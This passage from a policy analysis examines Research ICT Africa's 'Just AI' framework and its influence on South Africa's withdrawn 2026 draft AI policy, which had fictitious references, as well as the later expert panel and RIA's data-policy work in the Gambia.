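The recommendations for small firms are Dube's procurement reforms and the incentives for inclusive AI design in Makumbirofa's brief. Chetty also proposes regional hubs that rent out computing power and communal data trusts, which would manage data as a collective resource. Access to data could be harder to arrange than the other measures, because a start-up in Nairobi wants cheap data with few conditions, while a language community may want payment and a veto. Charging multinationals more than local firms could help, but someone would have to enforce the tiered terms.

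For affected communities, Chetty proposes mandatory impact assessments that draw on local knowledge, and Jonas Kgomo proposed a redress clause at the conference. Most AI rules rely on predicting harm before anyone uses a system. Kgomo's clause would take effect once harm became visible, which suits slow or cumulative damage such as the late-discovered misdiagnosis, but it would depend on records kept from when the system was in use.

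### Could an official use it?

A ministry could use the questions now as a checklist for a draft policy or tender, to catch matters that officials easily miss, such as who owns the data when a contract ends. Answering them is harder because the aims conflict. Loise Ochanda told the conference that Kenya's draft AI Bill presents AI as a route to development, although the data centres this would require are still limited. Building more would fit Chetty's call for regional computing hubs, but data centres use a lot of energy and water, and the framework also includes questions about environmental sustainability. Officials would have to choose between economic independence and the environment, and reasonable people would disagree about which should come first.

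The framework also rests on a normative premise that African ownership and control are part of justice. Someone who thinks a cheap foreign AI model would help a poor farmer most could work through the same questions and reach a different conclusion. Qualitative cases can show what the farmer could lose, but they can't settle that disagreement.

RIA planned to test the framework with policymakers, civil society and researchers. It set up the Just AI Lab in October 2025 to do so, and Research ICT Africa's *Africa Just AI Lab* describes workshops with governments and analyses of national strategies. The known users so far are RIA's own staff and fellows and the scholars who wrote for its conference. RIA takes the eighteen conference papers as proof that the framework works across many fields. They show that researchers can use it in their work, but RIA had invited papers on themes drawn from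 the framework, which made a favourable result more likely.

RIA has not named any government that has used the framework to change a law, a budget or a contract. That is a weak result, but the framework is only about a year old, and Yilma and Wodajo found that few African states had turned even their own AI strategies into legislation or other concrete measures.

RIA has been quicker to use the Just AI framework at the United Nations. Before the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, it published the essay collection *AI Futures* (2026). In Geneva, Chetty called for the dialogue to adopt Just AI as a common foundation, treat AI and data governance as inseparable, and give all countries a part in creating AI. According to RIA's *Embedding justice from Geneva to South Africa, the Sahel and onwards* (2026), she also wanted a global roadmap with measurable steps.

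### The growth-first objection

Some critics think Africa should regulate less and adopt AI faster. Zulu (2026) makes this case in *Why the Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft AI Policy is Justified*, written for the Free Market Foundation. Zulu argues that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, and that start-ups cannot absorb the compliance costs that large companies can. Zulu also argues that competition would remove bad systems better than officials could.

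African technologists make a milder version of the argument. In *Why Hasty AI Regulation Could Hurt Africa*, Gitau and colleagues accept some guardrails but think privacy and data protection laws are enough for now. They warn that strict regulation at this stage would leave "no ecosystem to regulate". Bronwyn Howell, a policy researcher in New Zealand, also said that early rules could stifle AI before people see its benefits (Ndlovu, 2024, *Experts disagree on AI regulation in South Africa*).

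Research ICT Africa's main answer is that regulation can reduce risks and encourage innovation at the same time. In an earlier brief, it looked for policies that were "risk-mitigating and opportunity-creating". Makumbirofa develops the point in her 2025 brief, where she argues that without such policies AI could disrupt jobs, distort competition, erode the tax base and widen inequality. Chetty rejects the critics' measure of success, the speed of adoption, because fast adoption is not a success if the public gains little.

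RIA's argument on data protection is stronger than Gitau's, because a law about personal data does nothing for a small firm that loses a bundled tender and little for a worker whose job disappears. RIA's case against Zulu is weaker. Dube herself lists heavy compliance demands among the barriers that keep small firms out, and Angella Ndaka, the conference's keynote speaker, warned that Kenya's AI Bill could overregulate African start-ups while global companies escaped. Mandatory audits, traceability and impact assessments would add to this burden unless regulators scaled them to a firm's size or to the harm its product could do.

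Zulu's remedy of freer markets is also incomplete, because it would not by itself change a government tender that only a multinational can win. Neither side has much evidence on whether AI laws slow adoption in Africa, because so few such laws are in force.

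## Advising governments in South Africa and the Gambia

South Africa is probably RIA's best chance to influence a national AI policy, because RIA works there and the government has been trying to write one since 2024. RIA researchers publicly criticised the government's first attempt, and one of them, Alison Gillwald, now sits on a panel advising on the latest attempt. In the Gambia, RIA worked on applying the AU Data Policy Framework, which it had helped prepare.

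### RIA's critique of the 2024 framework

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) produced a National AI Policy Framework in August 2024. Officials meant it as a first step towards a full policy or an AI Act. It had nine pillars, including talent, digital infrastructure, research and fairness.

Three members of RIA's staff, Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024), responded that November in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*. They approved of the framework's emphasis on evidence and on public value, by which they meant better services and less inequality. (They date the framework to 2025, which must be a slip.) But they wanted public value to be the centre of the document and thought that managing risk took up too much of it.

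They complained mainly about implementation. The framework didn't assign responsibilities or explain how different sectors would coordinate. It proposed a platform of interested parties to guide the work but didn't specify who could join or how they would make decisions. Budgets were already strained, and nobody had explained how to pay for new structures. The three researchers thought it was time to describe possible institutions, or at least to debate them.

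They also found the framework poorly connected to policy on trade, competition and development. They recommended tying it to South Africa's long-term National Development Plan 2030 and aligning it with UN and UNESCO agreements. They pointed to the AU's AI strategy as well.

Other gaps concerned who would benefit:

- **Affordability.** The framework dealt with internet coverage, but RIA's After Access surveys had found that cost keeps many people offline.
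- **Market power.** Companies with better data gain an advantage, and the framework had no clear way to prevent monopolies.
- **Hardware.** Firms in the United States, Europe and China control most of it, so RIA's researchers suggested trade agreements to secure long-term access.
- **Skills.** The framework confused teaching people about AI with using AI to teach, and it did little to keep skilled workers in the country. They asked for clear objectives and investment targets.

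In their critique, Timcke and colleagues repeatedly ask for clearer mechanisms but rarely describe one, and they don't recommend a lead regulator or estimate what it would cost. They also say the framework is too vague on the subjects it covers, yet want it to cover more, such as supply chains and workers' bargaining power.

### The draft policy of April 2026

Cabinet approved a full draft policy in the spring of 2026, and the DCDT published it on 10 April with sixty days for public comment. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) drew on the framework, 32 submissions about it and consultations within government. The department called it a work in progress. It proposed seven new bodies:

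| Proposed body | Main job |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate policy and monitor progress |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical governance, including on bias and privacy |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Check compliance, audit systems and issue certificates |
| AI Ombudsperson Office | Let people challenge automated decisions and get redress |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people when it is hard to establish who is liable |
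| National AI Safety Institute | Advance safety research and write guidelines |
| AI-powered monitoring centre | Track the efficiency of public services |

The ombudsperson and the insurance fund would have done the most for ordinary people. If software wrongly stopped a woman's welfare payment, she could have complained to the ombudsperson, and the fund could have paid her even if nobody could establish whether the agency or its supplier was at fault. The department modelled the fund on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which gets its money from a fuel levy, but named no similar source for the AI fund.

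The draft was also unclear about who would regulate AI. The regulator was an "Authority" in one section and a "Council" in the next. The department wanted an independent body to certify high-stakes systems, but didn't say whether this would be the regulator or another organisation. The ethics board was supposed to enforce rules, although it might be set up as a non-profit company. Existing regulators would keep their responsibilities and meet in a new forum coordinated by the DCDT, which would also oversee compliance itself.

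The department planned to finalise the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the timetable was published. It planned to design the institutions and find funding for them the following year.

### How closely the draft matched RIA's advice

On several points, the draft did what RIA's researchers had asked for in 2024.

| RIA's criticism of the framework | What the 2026 draft contained |
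|---|---|
| No clear responsibilities or funding | Roles for existing and new bodies, but with overlaps and no secured funding |
| Weak links to other policies | References to the National Development Plan, existing laws and the AU's AI strategy |
| Too little on affordability | Internet access as a socio-economic right, and monitoring of device prices |
| Dependence on foreign hardware | Plans to reduce dependence on the United States and China |
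| Loss of skilled workers | Measures to retain talent and involve South Africans abroad |
| AI treated as a single technology | Different controls for different kinds of AI and levels of risk |

The table can't show that the department followed RIA's advice. The department had 32 submissions to draw on, from organisations such as the Academy of Science of South Africa, the banking association and the City of Cape Town. Several could have raised the same points, and officials could have thought of the more obvious ones themselves.

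The draft was also 86 pages long and written to accommodate nearly everyone, so parts of it will match almost any critic's proposals. For example, it recommended using foreign cloud companies, then gave the "contrary view" that South Africa should build its own infrastructure.

The most suggestive match is "Just AI approach", the department's name for one of its options for regulating AI. The approach would redress inequality and bring economic and environmental rights into AI governance. RIA uses the same name for its own framework, which has similar aims. The phrase may well have come from RIA's work, though the passage doesn't credit RIA. Even if it did, this would be a small success for RIA, because the department also listed regulation by broad principles and a system of "guardrails", and didn't choose among the three.

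RIA's 2024 article shows what its researchers thought and when they published it, but not whether an official read it. Better evidence would be an RIA submission with a distinctive proposal and a later record of the department accepting it.

### The fictitious references

The draft lasted 16 days. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reported that at least six of the 67 entries in the draft's reference list were fictitious. One entry listed a *South African Journal of Philosophy* article on the legal framework for AI. Editors of that journal and two others told News24, which broke the story, that they had never published the articles listed. On 24 April, Article One, a public benefit organisation, wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about the references.

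Malatsi announced the withdrawal two days later. He accepted that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews. The department suspended two officials while it investigated. Its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, later told MPs that officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document.

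The formal withdrawal took longer. Cabinet's approval became public on 5 June, and the notice appeared in the Government Gazette on 12 June, according to MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026). By then the original deadline for comments had passed. RIA and anyone else who wanted to respond to the draft had little more than two weeks to do so before the minister abandoned it.

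Malatsi told MPs that few people had contested the policy's substance before the scandal over its false references. That is a weak defence, because the draft had been public for only a fortnight and had already attracted criticism. The technology investor Stafford Masie had warned in an open letter that the draft put governance ahead of investment in infrastructure.

Removing the six entries would probably have changed few of the proposals, but only because the department gave so little evidence for them. The footnotes mostly support definitions of terms such as machine learning, and they stop before the description of the new bodies. They contain nothing on why South Africa needed an insurance fund or whether one had worked elsewhere. In 2024 RIA's researchers had singled out the framework's commitment to evidence as one of its strengths, but the department did not keep to it.

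### Alison Gillwald and the expert panel

On 12 May, Malatsi appointed a panel to help repair the policy. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs it. The other members are Gillwald, the computer scientist Vukosi Marivate, the competition lawyer Heather Irvine, Tshepo Feela of the National Planning Commission, the cybersecurity specialist Jabu Mtsweni and the data privacy lawyer Lufuno Tshikalange.

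Gillwald is also a professor at the University of Cape Town. MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026) calls her an executive director, which is probably out of date because Pria Chetty now holds that post at RIA.

The panel advises the minister, and officials write the policy. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*, reported that its mandate has five parts:

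- Assess whether the withdrawn draft's positions are sound and its evidence adequate.
- Identify what officials should revise, expand or remove, and give reasons.
- Recommend genuine published sources to replace the fictitious ones and strengthen the evidence.
- Answer specific questions from the minister in writing.
- Review the new draft and advise whether it accurately reflects the panel's recommendations.

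These terms let the panel recommend dropping an entire proposal, but they require it to start from the withdrawn draft and from a document in which the department sets out the government's priorities. When replacing references, members risk looking for studies to support positions that officials had already chosen, even though an expert who started from the evidence might recommend something else.

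Rosman told MyBroadband that the department does not have to follow all of the panel's advice. Malatsi personally chose and contacted each member.

MPs objected to the arrangement when the department briefed them on 26 May. ITWeb reported that they questioned the panel's composition, selection criteria and extra cost, and asked why the minister had picked a handful of experts instead of holding a colloquium with many interested parties. Malatsi replied that the members would work without pay and that the department would cover only expenses such as travel and venues. He had wanted a group of manageable size with a balance of skills in research, governance, technology and cybersecurity, and he promised that officials would still consult other people.

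His answer settles the question of cost fairly well but doesn't explain why he chose these seven people over others with similar skills. Judging by their listed affiliations, none of them represents a trade union or community organisation. Consulting such groups later is worthwhile, but the panel and the department will have settled much of the agenda by then. RIA's own researchers have criticised participation that comes this late.

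Gillwald's seat shows that the minister values her expertise, and it gives her direct access to the people rewriting the policy, but they may not adopt RIA's ideas. She is one of seven members, the panel gives advice collectively, and her views may differ from RIA's.

RIA's work is most likely to influence the policy as evidence. Its After Access survey covers South Africa, and the panel has to recommend published sources. If the new draft used the survey to justify spending on affordable internet access, for example, RIA could claim a specific contribution. If the department published the panel's written opinions, they would help to establish who had recommended the survey.

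### The delayed redraft

In May the department expected the panel to review the policy in July, officials to draft until September and Cabinet to give its approval by December, according to The Citizen. Public comment would start in January 2027, and Malatsi hoped to finish the policy by the end of the financial year in March.

The approach appeared to change in July, when *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the government would issue guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. The April draft had already included sector strategies, but under a national policy.

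Sector strategies make sense where the risks differ, as they do between a hospital and a bank. But they would make the coordination that RIA's researchers asked for in 2024 even more important. A health insurer might have to follow separate strategies for health, finance and data protection, and someone would have to resolve the conflicts between them.

By late October the schedule had slipped. According to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, the new draft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. March had been the target for the finished policy. If Cabinet approves the draft then and allows another sixty days for comment, the consultation will close in May at the earliest, almost three years after the framework appeared.

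The department is keeping the text private for now. Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that officials working on it told Parliament's communications committee in November that they had no mandate to brief MPs. MPs are also considering a dedicated AI Act. Some of RIA's fellows have called for binding rules. An Act could create binding duties and give a regulator legal powers, which a policy cannot do by itself, but Parliament would need time to write and pass it.

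Governments often keep drafts confidential until Cabinet has seen them, and officials may have had little choice. But after the first draft's failure, the secrecy is a problem because outsiders can't check the new references or see which of the panel's recommendations the department has accepted. It is also unclear how much Gillwald has changed the policy so far.

### Technical assistance in the Gambia

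In the Gambia, RIA worked on domesticating the AU Data Policy Framework, which means turning the AU's guidance into national policy, law and institutions. This raises practical questions that a continental framework leaves open. The AU can encourage governments to share non-personal data, for instance, but a national government has to decide which ministry will release it, who will remove personal details, who will pay for the work and where people can complain. RIA knew the framework well, but it also had an interest in showing that the framework was useful, so its account of the results would need support from Gambian officials or the people affected.

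RIA took part in putting the framework into practice in the Gambia, but it is unclear what the work achieved, including whether the country has adopted a data policy or law as a result or whether its institutions now manage data differently.

In principle, technical assistance can provide stronger evidence of influence than an article or a seat on a panel. An adviser usually leaves behind terms of reference, drafts and comments, which a researcher can compare with the text that the government adopts. RIA probably also had fewer other advisers to compete with in the Gambia, which is much smaller than South Africa. But if officials copied a paragraph from RIA into a policy, that would only prove influence on its wording. To show a practical effect, a researcher would need to find, for example, a public body that had begun to share data safely because of the new rules, and still had the staff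 and money to do so after RIA's advisers had left.
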